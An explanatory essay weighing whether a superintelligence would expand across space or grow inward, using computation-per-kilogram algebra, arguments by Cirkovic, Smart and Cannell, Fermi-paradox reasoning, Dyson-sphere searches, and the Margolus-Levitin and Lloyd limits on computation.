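# Whether a superintelligence would shrink or expand: computation per unit of matter against material growth

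## What a shrinking footprint would mean

A superintelligence would far exceed the best human minds in nearly every field. Astronomers, futurists and AI researchers disagree about how much room one would take up. It might spread through its own planetary system and then to other stars, because more matter and energy would let it think and do more. Or it might use matter so efficiently that it could stay in one place and perhaps need less than humanity uses now. The answer bears on why astronomers see no trace of older civilisations among the stars.

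Ćirković (2008), in *Against the Empire*, calls the two outcomes the "empire-state" and the "city-state". An empire-state meets only soft limits to growth and keeps adding territory. A city-state meets hard limits, stays near home and puts its effort into computing better, partly because delay and noise make a sprawling system less efficient. Ćirković thinks the city-state is more likely, and John Smart goes further in *The transcension hypothesis*, in which all sufficiently advanced civilisations withdraw into "inner space". But Ćirković's city-state stays at home without shrinking. It uses all the energy of its home planetary system, which for a civilisation living off the Sun would be about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, more than ten trillion times what humanity uses today. It is also possible for a civilisation to spread widely while hardly growing. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion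 Filter* (2026) describes one that does most of its computing in efficient local sites while it sends cheap probes and archives to nearby stars.

Most writers who expect a superintelligence expect it to come from an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems improve AI systems and capability rises much faster than before. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that, because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), from the policy research institute GovAI, puts the speed roughly at years of AI progress in months or less. It also cites a figure from the AI company Anthropic, whose systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision in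 August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier. Writers disagree about whether an explosion has begun. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites a guess by the evaluator METR that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, and Ramez Naam's reply that each gain in capability produces a smaller speed-up than the last. None of this determines how large a superintelligence would be, since an explosion could happen inside one building or across a solar system.

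### Four footprints of one machine

People usually estimate a machine's thinking power by the number of operations it performs each second, where an operation is one arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. The counts are so large that people compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so a millionfold rise is six orders of magnitude. The count also depends heavily on the number format. According to Lenovo's specifications, one of NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra chips does up to 9,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers but only 1.25 trillion on more precise 64-bit numbers. A comparison between two machines is nearly meaningless unless both counts use the same format.

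Size has at least four measures, and an AI machine can be small by some and large by others. The NVL72, a cabinet that holds 72 of these chips, has a volume of 1.6 cubic metres and a fully loaded mass of about 1.5 tonnes (3,300 pounds), according to HPE. Its rated power is 135 kilowatts, roughly the average draw of a hundred American homes. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, which in empty space can only be radiated away. An ideal surface at 300 kelvin (27 °C) radiates about 460 watts per square metre, so the cabinet would need some 290 square metres of radiating area, a little more than a tennis court. On Earth, air and water carry the heat away before it is radiated into space.

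Each of these is a footprint, and they need not change together. The successor rack, Vera Rubin, uses a later version of the same cabinet design. NVIDIA rates it at 1,260 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second. The comparable figure for the older rack is about 324 quadrillion, which is half of Lenovo's number because Lenovo counts a shortcut in which the chips skip over zeros. Peak power rose from 155 kilowatts to as much as 240, according to GIGABYTE's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*. So in a cabinet of almost the same size, computation nearly quadrupled, power rose by about half, and each operation used about 60% less energy.

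### Total computation, mass and density

Mass is the natural place to start, because matter is what an expanding civilisation would take. Write m for the mass in use, in kilograms, and κ (the Greek letter kappa) for computational density, the operations per second that each of those kilograms performs. Total computation, C, is then

C = m × κ

By definition, total computation C is the mass in use, m, multiplied by the computation per kilogram, κ. For the older rack, 1,500 kilograms at about 2.2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per kilogram gives 3.2 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. The values of m and κ depend on what counts as "in use". The 1,500 kilograms exclude the power station, the pumps and the building, and including them would raise m and lower κ but leave C unchanged. Any claim that mass has fallen must therefore include the same kinds of equipment before and after.

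What matters for shrinking is change over time. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so with g for growth rate:

g(C) = g(m) + g(κ)

Computation can grow through more mass or through more operations from the same mass. Total growth is exactly the sum of the two when growth is measured in doublings or orders of magnitude. Yearly percentages add only approximately. For example, 20% more mass with 50% more computation per unit of mass gives 80% more computation, not 70%.

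Rearranging gives g(m) = g(C) − g(κ), so mass falls if and only if total computation grows more slowly than density. If computation doubles every year and density doubles every two years, mass has to double every two years. With the two rates swapped, mass halves every two years.

The same line of algebra shows why a mind that kept adding computation could not shrink forever. Once κ reaches its physical limit, g(κ) is zero and C can grow only if m grows. *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014) bases its case for expansion on this point, arguing that once technology reaches fundamental limits on the home world, capability can increase only through more resources. That argument still allows a long period of shrinking first. Its length depends on how many factors of ten separate today's density from the limit, and on how fast C grows.

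### Three claims that sound alike

Arguments for a small superintelligence tend to start from one of three claims and finish with another.

The density claim is that κ, computation per unit of matter, grows faster than m, the amount of matter used. This means more than half of the growth in computation, counted in orders of magnitude, comes from using matter better and the rest from using more of it.

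The per-unit claim is that each unit of capability needs less matter. If capability is measured in operations, the matter per unit is 1/κ, so any increase in the density κ makes the claim true.

The total claim is that m itself falls. Only this one describes a shrinking mass footprint.

As long as computation is growing, the total claim implies the density claim, and the density claim implies the per-unit claim, but the reverse implications don't hold. In the table below, density rises 1,000-fold in every row, so each operation takes a thousandth of the matter it took before. Only the growth of total computation varies.

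| Growth of C | Mass in use | A 1.5-tonne machine becomes | Density claim | Per-unit claim | Total claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000,000-fold | 10,000 times as much | 15,000 tonnes | fails | holds | fails |
| 10,000-fold | 10 times as much | 15 tonnes | holds | holds | fails |
| 1,000-fold | unchanged | 1.5 tonnes | holds | holds | fails |
| 100-fold | one tenth | 150 kilograms | holds | holds | holds |

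In the row with 10,000-fold growth in computation, density rises 1,000-fold, far more than the machine's mass, but the machine still ends up ten times heavier. It would shrink only if demand for computation grew less than 1,000-fold, and the physics of computation per kilogram cannot establish that. Demand also depends on density. If an intelligence runs more computation because each unit needs less matter, a rise in κ raises C too, and part or all of the saving disappears.

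### Where software comes in

Better software raises what a machine can do without any change to the chips. If a new algorithm does a job in a tenth of the operations, every kilogram accomplishes ten times more while κ stays exactly where it was. The cleanest way to handle this is to reserve κ for operations per kilogram and give software a factor of its own, a, for the useful work that each operation yields. Capability, E, is then

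E = a × m × κ

and mass falls when g(E) is less than g(a) + g(κ). Both a and κ count toward the per-unit claim. Only κ has a known physical ceiling, though. The limit on a varies with the task, and for most tasks nobody knows where it lies.

The factor a also requires a "unit of capability" to mean a fixed amount of work at a fixed quality. Otherwise, the per-unit claim may not be true. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) measures progress in "effective compute", which is close to E, and equates roughly a thousandfold increase in it with one jump the size of that between OpenAI's language models GPT-3 and GPT-4. By that measure, each new step in ability takes about a thousand times as much effective compute as the step before. A system could therefore do today's work with less and less matter and still need more matter to become more capable, unless a × κ rose a thousandfold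 between one step and the next.

Forethought, a research group, divides an intelligence explosion into three feedback loops that roughly match the three factors. AI that writes better AI software raises a. AI that designs better chips raises the operations done per joule and usually κ too. AI and robots that build more chip factories raise m. Forethought very roughly estimates that software could improve by about 12 orders of magnitude and chip technology by 6. It estimates that chip production could grow by 5 using energy captured on Earth, and by a further 9 if space-based solar power could capture the Sun's whole output.

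The two hardware estimates concern power, not mass, and all the estimates are limits, not forecasts. But the same algebra works for power, with operations per joule in place of κ. If every loop ran to its limit, energy per unit of capability would fall by 18 orders of magnitude, and the power footprint would still grow by between 5 and 14. Whether the density claim, restated for power, would hold depends on the energy source and on whether software counts as density. With hardware alone, it would hold narrowly for Earth's energy (6 orders of magnitude against 5) and fail for the Sun's (6 against 14). With software included, it would hold even for the Sun's energy (18 against 14). People could therefore agree on every number and still disagree about whether efficiency had grown more than the footprint, which is a good reason to keep software separate from κ.

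The loops also differ in speed. Forethought estimates that training a new model takes about three months, while new chip factories take years to build. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, finds that the time each trip around the feedback loop takes is pivotal to any explosion, and that growth cannot approach infinity at a finite date unless that time rapidly approaches zero. At first, an explosion would probably draw mostly on software and chip design, which need little new matter. That makes an early phase of inward growth plausible, but mass might not fall even then, since factories would keep making chips.

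Whether total computation would grow more slowly than density depends on how far κ can rise, how much power and radiating area dense computing needs, how signal delay limits the size of a fast mind, how quickly new matter could be brought into use, and how much computation a superintelligence would want. Writers who expect it to turn inward rely on several of these factors, and their case comes first.

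## The case for turning inward

Writers who expect advanced intelligence to turn inward give different reasons. John Smart, a futurist, argues from the history of the universe, Ćirković from what minds would want once they stopped being animals, and Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, from the return on investment. All three add that astronomers have found no alien civilisations, as one would expect if advanced civilisations stay compact.

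### Smart's trend toward density

Prisco (2002), in *Practical Cosmology*, summarised an early version of Smart's idea, in which a civilisation learns to contact others or to spread, and shortly afterwards learns to leave ordinary space for somewhere more attractive and does so. The idea depends heavily on the timing, because a civilisation that learned to leave only much later would already have spread.

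*Evo Devo Universe?* (Smart 2009), a chapter of NASA's *Cosmos and Culture*, describes the mechanism more fully. Smart calls it STEM compression, after space, time, energy and matter, and it combines two trends. Newer complex systems are denser, meaning that they occupy smaller regions, change faster and pass more energy and matter through each gram. They are also more efficient, using less space, time, energy and matter for each standard computation. As evidence, Smart argues that the most complex structures in the universe were at first spread everywhere, then became steadily more local, concentrating in galaxies, in stars within galaxies, in planetary systems, in life on special planets, in cities and soon in intelligent technology.

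In *The transcension hypothesis* (2012), Smart follows the series to a "black-hole-like destination", attractive partly because some physicists regard black holes as ideal computers. He thinks civilisations develop somewhat like embryos, through predictable main stages. He calls those that stay in ordinary space "developmental failures" and thinks they are very rare.

The argument is that the leading systems have become denser and more efficient throughout the history of the universe because of a general law of development, that this law will hold until it reaches a physical limit, and that advanced intelligence will therefore end up extremely small. The efficiency trend is almost exactly the per-unit claim, and the conclusion is close to the total claim, at least if size means volume. But the conclusion doesn't follow without data on how much matter all the leading systems use together,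 which the series doesn't include.

Smart's series records where each new kind of system first appears, but not how far it spreads afterwards. Life probably began in a small place and then covered the planet. Cities and computer chips also started out few and small, then multiplied. The series is therefore also consistent with a pattern of starting small and then spreading, which predicts that a superintelligence would expand.

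The early steps of the series go from galaxies to planetary systems to planets, each of which is part of the one before. A part is always smaller than the whole, so any list ordered this way will show complexity becoming more local. A list of single cells, animals, tribes, nations and the world economy would show the opposite, because each is larger than the one before.

Mass density also stopped rising long ago. The Earth averages about 5,500 kilograms per cubic metre, a human body about 1,000, and the older NVIDIA cabinet about 940. A black hole with the Earth's mass would average roughly 2 × 10³⁰, so the trend to black-hole density would have to resume after a very long pause and then continue for 27 orders of magnitude.

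Smart could reply that the relevant density is energy flow per gram, which has risen. The 2009 chapter gives perhaps 10⁷ ergs per second per gram (1 kilowatt per kilogram) for modern technological society and 10¹² (100,000 kilowatts per kilogram) for future autonomous computers. But energy flow is a poor measure of computation. A 1,500-watt hair dryer that weighs half a kilogram uses 3 kilowatts per kilogram, over thirty times as much as the AI cabinet. A rising energy flow per gram also doesn't support the case for a small power footprint, because if each kilogram draws 100,000 times as much power, total power falls only if mass falls more than 100,000-fold.

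To argue that history is speeding up, Smart relies on fifteen lists of key events that the futurist Ray Kurzweil compiled. Smart concedes that choosing the events is subjective but thinks the acceleration appears real because the lists are at least partly independent. A reader who objected to a similar argument by Cannell pointed out that people notice less the further back they look. On that view, a calendar that lists cave paintings alongside the formation of the Milky Way is not a neutral record of complexity. All fifteen lists would share this bias if people living now made them.

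Even if the trend is real, Smart's own chapter gives a reason to doubt that it would continue to the end. Smart argues that each kind of system goes through a burst of novelty and then stalls. Stars finished making the chemical elements useful for life billions of years ago, and no new animal body plans have appeared for about 550 million years. Smart adds that acceleration cannot continue forever in a finite universe. By this reasoning, technology should stall too, but the series doesn't show whether this would happen near black-hole density or far short of it. In a later essay on the blog Centauri Dreams, Smart still believed that "our destiny is density, and dematerialization", and hoped that some future science of networks might prove it.

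### Two ways to rank a civilisation

Part of the disagreement comes from what people count as advanced. In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev ranked civilisations by the energy they use, so a civilisation advances on his scale by using more of it. Type I uses about as much as humanity did at the time, 4 × 10¹² watts. Type II uses the whole output of a star, about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, and Type III the output of a galaxy, about 4 × 10³⁷.

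The cosmologist John Barrow proposed a scale that runs the other way, ranking civilisations by the smallest things they can engineer. It goes from objects about the builders' own size down through genes, molecules, atoms, atomic nuclei and elementary particles to the structure of space and time. Centauri Dreams, drawing on the philosopher Clément Vidal, argues that there is more to explore at small scales than at large ones. Counting from one metre, there are about 27 factors of ten up to the size of the observable universe and 35 down to the Planck length, where known physics stops working. Building at smaller scales also avoids the delays that the speed of light imposes on large systems.

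But the existence of smaller length scales doesn't mean they can be used for computation, since nobody knows how to build a computer from anything much smaller than an atom. Barrow's scale bears on how high κ could go, while Kardashev's depends on total energy use, so a civilisation can advance on both at once. One that could engineer atomic nuclei might well also capture all the light of its star.

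### Ćirković and the end of biological motives

Ćirković's city-state would be a Type II civilisation, and he tries to explain why it would stop there. He traces human expansion to natural selection, which favours creatures that fill every available niche and leave many offspring. Many futurists expect advanced civilisations to become postbiological, made of machines or of human minds copied into computers. Such beings would have no genes to pass on and no biological competitors, and they could copy themselves easily. Ćirković finds it odd that the same futurists explain human behaviour by evolution yet expect minds that no longer evolve in that way to keep colonising.

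An economic motive for expansion might remain, but Ćirković argues that molecular nanotechnology, machinery built atom by atom, would make resources go much further. Home supplies are also larger than they look, because a star converts less than 1% of its mass into usable energy by fusion, and the gravitational field of the dead star left behind holds at least ten times as much. Expansion has costs that may outweigh its benefits. Rivals may already hold the best sites, settlers would contaminate living planets, and a government with a large colonial force might turn it on its own citizens. Ćirković concludes that advanced civilisations will mostly optimise what they have and monitor the rest of the galaxy with tiny probes.

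The point about nanotechnology concerns how much computation each unit of matter can do. If a civilisation also stops adding matter while it keeps improving its computers, its computation becomes denser. The civilisation as a whole stops growing, but it does not shrink.

The argument is weakest where it infers that a civilisation without biological motives would have no motive to expand, because other motives could replace them. Ćirković suggests one, the "Intelligence Principle" of the historian Steven Dick, according to which improving knowledge and intelligence is the central drive of cultural evolution. A civilisation with that drive might want more matter once better use of its existing matter stopped bringing gains, and fear of rivals could have the same effect. Ćirković does show that expansion isn't inevitable, though many writers on the subject had assumed it was. He calls his two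 models "oversimplified and extreme", and his evidence is too thin to show that most civilisations would follow either one.

### Cannell and the cost of starships

In *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*, a 2011 LessWrong post, Cannell argues that starships and better computers compete for a civilisation's resources. Starships need enormous amounts of energy and would take hundreds of years to settle another system, even if nothing went wrong. Investment in better computers yields returns in a few years. Cannell therefore concludes that a growing civilisation will always have a better use for its resources at home. Each improvement in computing also makes leaving less attractive, because the same resources would now produce more on Earth and the trip would feel longer to faster minds.

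Turning inward appears to allow much faster growth than founding colonies. Suppose a colony doubles a civilisation's population after a century, while a population of AI systems at home doubles every three years, in line with Moore's law, the long-running trend toward more transistors on each chip. Over that century, the population at home doubles about 33 times and grows to some ten billion times its original size.

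That supports the density claim for as long as the doublings last. It doesn't support the total claim, since a civilisation that earns a high return on computers will build more of them as well as better ones. It also doesn't show that nobody will ever leave. Cannell's readers replied that minds running a million times faster than ours would reach the limits of chip technology within a few calendar years, after which the first to reach the stars would have a lasting advantage. Cannell answered that growth has been exponential throughout history and that nothing suggests it will stop. This extrapolation is much like Smart's and needs the same kind of support.

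A rich civilisation might use almost none of its resources to launch one ship, and could keep growing at home. Another reader imagined a separate culture on every acre of the Earth, about 126 billion by the reader's count, and thought at least one would probably launch something eventually. A mind that found the trip tedious could slow its own thinking until the journey seemed short.

By 2015 Cannell had developed a physical version of the argument. The best computers would need very little energy, so a civilisation would be short of metal and cold places to put it, and a swarm of solar collectors around a star would have no lasting use. Cannell no longer ruled out all expansion, but thought it depended on how long a civilisation takes to get from our level to its final state. If that takes 100 years, it will probably never leave its planet. If it takes 1,000 years, it might send a few probes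 and build a temporary swarm, and if it takes much longer, it would settle nearby matter. The argument weakens the case for harvesting starlight, but if metal limits computation, a civilisation has more reason to take planets and asteroids for their metal.

### The silent sky

The absence of any sign of other civilisations is known as the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi. It seems paradoxical because other civilisations have had plenty of time to leave signs. Ćirković cites an estimate that the median Earth-like planet in the Milky Way is 1.8 billion years older than ours, so a typical civilisation should have had about that much of a head start on us.

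Cannell argues that the absence of any sign of alien civilisations is evidence for turning inward. Either many civilisations exist or none do, and civilisations either expand or turn inward, which gives four combinations. The silence rules out only the combination in which many civilisations exist and expand. If the four were equally likely at first, the remaining three each have a probability of 1/3. Civilisations turn inward in two of these, so the probability of turning inward rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

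The result depends heavily on the starting point. Let a be the prior probability that other civilisations are common and q the prior probability that civilisations turn inward, and treat the two as independent. The silence removes a probability of a(1 − q), so

P(inward, given silence) = q / (1 − a(1 − q))

Equivalently, the silence multiplies the odds of inward over outward by 1/(1 − a). With q at one half, the formula gives these results.

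| Prior that others are common | Inward, after the silence | No others, after the silence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.3% | 99.5% |
| 50% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 90% | 90.9% | 18.2% |
| 99% | 99.0% | 2.0% |

If other civilisations were unlikely to exist from the start, their silence is unsurprising and is almost no evidence about how civilisations behave. Even in Cannell's case, where all the hypotheses have equal priors, the silence raises the probability that no others exist by exactly as much as the probability that they exist but turn inward.

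Estimates of how common other civilisations are usually use the Drake equation, which multiplies factors such as the rate at which stars form and the chance that life begins on a suitable planet. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) replaced the usual single guesses with ranges that reflect how little anyone knows about some of the factors. It found a large probability of little or no alien life, even with the optimistic estimates in the existing literature. It also argues that the silence should change people's estimates most for the factors they know least about, which makes it evidence mainly that life is rare. The paper's estimate puts the prior probability that others are common well below the 99% at which the silence would nearly settle the matter in favour of turning inward.

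The four cases also leave out the possibility that some civilisations expand and others don't. Silence would then require nearly every civilisation to stay compact, because a single expanding one could fill a galaxy. Suppose 1,000 civilisations have arisen in the Milky Way and each independently has a 99% chance of staying compact. The chance that all of them do is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. For an even chance of silence, each would need about a 99.93% chance of staying compact. If separate groups within a civilisation can also launch ships, the number of decisions is much larger and the required probability is even higher.

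Smart and Cannell would reject the assumption of independence. Smart compares civilisations to embryos of one species, and Cannell has argued that physics is the same everywhere, so every civilisation follows the same technological path. If that is right, a thousand civilisations behave like one, and the calculation above doesn't apply. But the same physics only guarantees the same options, and two civilisations can choose differently if they want different things. Smart's comparison also permits a few failures, and a few could be enough. If only one civilisation in 1,000 expanded, a galaxy with a million of them would still contain 1,000 expanders.

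The economist Robin Hanson and three co-authors go further and argue that quiet civilisations must also be rare. Humans seem to have appeared surprisingly early in the history of the universe. One explanation is that expanding, or "loud", civilisations will eventually fill most of space and leave no room for latecomers. If loud civilisations grow out of quiet ones, quiet ones can be common only if very few ever turn loud. They estimate that fewer than about one in 10,000 would have to turn loud for us to expect that even one other quiet civilisation had ever been active in our galaxy. Moore (2022), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, calls their paper a significant advance. Its conclusion depends on loud civilisations being the reason humans are early.

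The inward explanation still has defenders. *The Fermi paradox and the supercivilization hypothesis* (2026) proposes that we cannot detect advanced civilisations because they have already transcended. That would explain the silence, but so would an empty galaxy, and the silence is not independent support for a hypothesis designed to explain it.

### What the telescopes have found

Searches for large structures are a more direct test. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed that an advanced civilisation might surround its star with energy collectors. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of the field, explains that Dyson had in mind a swarm of orbiting collectors, since a solid shell would be unstable. Such a structure, called a Dyson sphere, would absorb starlight and give off waste heat, mostly as infrared light. At 300 kelvin it would shine most brightly at a wavelength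 of about 10 micrometres, where ordinary stars are faint.

Ćirković expects efficient civilisations to be nearly invisible, and compares wasteful ones to cities whose street lamps light up the sky. The comparison works for stray radio signals and lamplight but much less well for heat, because energy that does useful work also ends up as heat. A city-state that used its star's whole output would have to radiate all of it as heat, however efficient it was. It could hide by running very cold or by using much less energy, but Dyson-sphere searches can detect a city-state that uses its star's whole output at ordinary temperatures.

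The largest such search, Project Hephaistos, examined about 5 million stars within 300 parsecs (roughly 1,000 light years). In 2024 its team reported seven candidates, all small, dim stars known as M dwarfs, with unexplained infrared light amounting to about 7% to 17% of their total light. The infrared light may have an ordinary explanation. *Project Hephaistos* (2026), which followed up ten candidates, describes waste heat as an ambiguous sign. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026) reports one estimate that chance alignments with a rare kind of dusty galaxy could account for all seven.

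In *Project Hephaistos*, Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) then pointed the James Webb Space Telescope at two of the seven candidates. The infrared light came from background galaxies only about one arcsecond from each star. The older WISE telescope had blurred the galaxies and stars together because its resolution at those wavelengths was only 6 to 12 arcseconds. One galaxy appears to contain a dust-covered quasar, and the other is forming stars rapidly. They also cite an analysis that found the infrared light was displaced from the star for most of the candidates, as it would be if it came from a background galaxy.

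If the remaining candidates fail too, the search will have found no Dyson spheres among 5 million stars. The true rate would then probably be below about one per 1.7 million stars, by the standard rule that finding nothing among N objects puts the rate below 3/N with 95% confidence. The real limit is weaker, since the search would have missed structures that covered little of their star or resembled dusty young stars. Even one per 1.7 million would allow about 60,000 Dyson spheres in a galaxy of 100 billion stars.

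Other astronomers look for waste heat from whole galaxies, which would be a sign of an empire-state. *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies* (2026) sets upper limits for individual galaxies and then, with the same 3/N rule, for the share of galaxies that could host such a civilisation. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2026) describes a 2026 analysis of about 20,000 nearby galaxies that limited the share of starlight captured to between 1.7% and 2.9%, depending on the temperature of the collectors. That method cannot tell technology from dust, so the Ĝ team models each galaxy's stars and dust together. Ordinary dust emits infrared and also reddens the light from glowing gas. Collectors need not redden it, so the team can tell the two apart. The team says its method could detect a civilisation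 that used as little as 4–5% of its galaxy's starlight.

Astronomers have confirmed no civilisation in any of these searches. This is fairly good evidence against heavy users of starlight in the galaxies they have checked, but much weaker evidence that anyone has turned inward. A million city-states in a galaxy of 100 billion stars would use 0.001% of its light, about 4,000 times too little for the Ĝ method to detect. A galaxy full of city-states would therefore look the same as an empty one, or one full of probes that used little power.

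Smart has made predictions that could, in principle, distinguish these possibilities. *The transcension hypothesis* predicts that the radio, radar and television signals leaking from a young civilisation will stop "without exception" as it enters its intelligence explosion, and that the visible traces of its planet will later disappear too. Smart also expects an inner ring of the galaxy, where civilisations arose first, to contain far fewer planets with signs of life than the regions farther out.

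Astronomers cannot run the radio test until they detect signals from another civilisation. Even then, the signals might stop because the civilisation had moved from broadcast towers to optical fibre. The planet test looks better but would require surveys for life across thousands of light years. Planets nearer the galactic centre are also closer to exploding stars, which may have killed life there. To support Smart, astronomers would need to find that the planets themselves were missing, since exploding stars would leave lifeless planets in place.

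Such a discovery would fit badly with the total claim. If a civilisation had packed its Earth-like planet into a black hole, the hole would be less than two centimetres across and have a mass of 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms, billions of times the mass of everything people have ever built.

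## How much computation a kilogram could do

Smart's and Cannell's arguments both require computational density, κ, to keep rising for a long time, which is possible only if the limits of physics lie far above today's machines. The highest limit comes from quantum mechanics and depends only on how much energy a machine contains. Lower limits apply to any machine that engineers can imagine building, because they don't know how to use more than a tiny share of a kilogram's energy for computation.

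### Energy limits speed

To compute, a machine has to move from one state to another that is clearly different. Physicists call two quantum states orthogonal if a single measurement can always tell them apart, so the shortest time in which a system can reach an orthogonal state is a natural measure of its fastest possible operation. Margolus and Levitin (1998), in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that this time, t, has a minimum:

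t ≥ πħ / 2E

A system can perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second, where E is its average energy in joules, measured from the lowest energy it can have, and ħ is Planck's reduced constant, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. This is about 6 × 10³³ operations per second for every joule.

Energy matters because a quantum state is usually a blend of components with different energies, each oscillating at a frequency proportional to its energy. The state becomes orthogonal to its starting point when the components are so far out of step that their overlaps with the original state cancel. For a given average energy E, this happens fastest in an equal blend of one component with zero energy and another with energy 2E. After a time of πħ/2E, the second component has gone through half a cycle, and the state is orthogonal to the original.

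To prove that no other blend is faster, Margolus and Levitin write the overlap as a sum, S. A component with weight p and energy ε contributes p cos(εt/ħ) to the real part of S and −p sin(εt/ħ) to the imaginary part. For any x of zero or more, cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Applying this inequality to every component and adding the results gives

Re S ≥ 1 − 2Et/πħ + (2/π) Im S

When the two states are orthogonal, S is zero, so its real and imaginary parts are both zero. The inequality then becomes 0 ≥ 1 − 2Et/πħ, which rearranges to the bound t ≥ πħ/2E.

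Physicists already had a bound of the same form that used the spread in a system's energy instead of the average. It doesn't limit how fast a machine with a fixed energy supply can compute, because the spread can be arbitrarily large for the same average. *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics* (Levitin and Toffoli, 2009) showed that a system can reach both bounds exactly only when the spread in its energy equals the average.

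Real machines would fall somewhat short of this limit. The full rate applies to a system that flips back and forth between two states, and one that runs through a long sequence of new states can go only half as fast. According to *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025), a "faithful" state, in which every possible state has some probability, can never reach the limit. Heat and noise tend to produce such states.

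In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd used the bound to work out the most that a kilogram could compute. Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, starts from Einstein's formula E = mc², which gives a kilogram 8.99 × 10¹⁶ joules of rest energy, the energy it has simply by having mass. HPCwire (2000) compared this to the output of all the world's nuclear power plants over 72 hours. If all of it went into computing, the kilogram would perform

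2 × (8.99 × 10¹⁶) / (π × 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴) ≈ 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second

The limit does not depend on the computer's design. Dividing the energy among a thousand logic gates, the parts that carry out single operations, makes each gate a thousand times slower, so the total number of operations per second stays the same. Hans Bremermann proposed a limit a quarter as large in the 1960s, but *Quantum speed limits* (2017), a review of the field, notes that other physicists have largely disputed its derivation.

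Lloyd's figure also depends on the disputed assumption that every operation has to take the machine to an orthogonal state. *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) describes a design that avoids this requirement. It adds a clock, a row of quantum bits with one for each step of the calculation, and spreads the machine's state over many steps at once in a broad wave. As the wave travels along the clock, the machine carries out the whole calculation while passing through only about three orthogonal states. The number of operations per unit of energy then grows in proportion to the length of the calculation. Jordan concludes that energy alone doesn't limit computing speed, and that a limit also requires a cap on how densely matter can store information or on how fast signals can travel.

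The ratio in Jordan's design improves because the energy falls as the calculation gets longer, not because the machine speeds up. Each step also needs another quantum bit, which adds mass. The design therefore doesn't show that a kilogram can exceed Lloyd's figure of 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, but it does show that the theorem alone doesn't rule this out.

### The ultimate laptop

Lloyd imagined a one-kilogram, one-litre computer running at the limit, which he called the "ultimate laptop". Its memory depends on its entropy, which measures how many distinct arrangements its contents could take. To estimate the maximum entropy, Lloyd treated the litre as a box of pure radiation holding all the kilogram's energy. The box would have a temperature of 5.87 × 10⁸ kelvin, nearly 40 times that of the Sun's core, and could hold about 2 × 10³¹ bits. Each bit would flip more than 10¹⁹ times a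 second.

To reach this state, all the laptop's matter would have to become energy. Lloyd and Ng (2004) point out in *Black Hole Computers* that a kilogram converted entirely into energy is, in effect, a 20-megaton hydrogen bomb. Nobody knows of a container that could hold that energy or a way to control its particles so that they run a program. Engineers run existing quantum computers at low energies and temperatures because that makes them easier to control.

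A computer also has to detect its errors and discard the unwanted bits as heat. The laptop's surface could radiate only about one bit for every ten billion operations, so its error rate would have to be lower than that. Even then, it would need 4 × 10²⁶ watts flowing through it, slightly more than the Sun's total output. Lloyd takes this as a sign that a real computer would have to run far below the maximum speed.

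### Squeezing adds no operations

The formula 2E/πħ depends on the kilogram's energy but not its volume. A kilogram can be no smaller than a black hole with a radius of about 1.5 × 10⁻²⁷ metres. Compressing the laptop to that size would shrink its volume by a factor of about 10⁷⁷, and it would still perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second.

In a black hole, though, the parts of the machine could communicate faster. Light takes about a third of a billionth of a second to cross the one-litre laptop, and each bit flips billions of times before the light gets across, so the laptop would have to work as a huge number of nearly independent processors. A signal takes about as long to travel around the black hole as a bit takes to flip, so every part can respond to every other part at each step. That would help with calculations whose steps must be done in order.

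Compressing the laptop reduces its memory. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein found that a system with energy E that fits inside a sphere of radius R can hold at most 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits, where c is the speed of light. For one kilogram, that is about 2.6 × 10⁴³ bits per metre of radius, so halving the radius halves this limit. The ultimate laptop holds far less than its Bekenstein bound, but a black hole reaches the bound exactly. A one-kilogram black hole stores 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits, or about 5,000 terabytes, so compressing the laptop into one would leave it with about one part in 10¹⁵ of its original memory.

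Neither Smart's trend toward smaller systems nor progress on Barrow's scale necessarily raises κ. Building smaller helps today because it fits more transistors into each gram and lets each one switch with less energy. Once a design uses every atom, the only way to raise κ further is to use more of each atom's energy for computation.

### A ladder of ceilings

Chip makers count arithmetic operations, while the Margolus–Levitin bound applies to elementary ones, such as flipping a single bit. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers by the schoolbook method takes 64 simple gates and 56 one-bit adders, or roughly 340 gates at about five per adder. Adding the result to a 32-bit running total takes another 160. Chip makers usually count the multiplication and the addition as two operations, so each 8-bit operation takes about 250 elementary ones. The exact number depends on the circuit and the number format,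 but a threefold error would change the headroom by only about half an order of magnitude.

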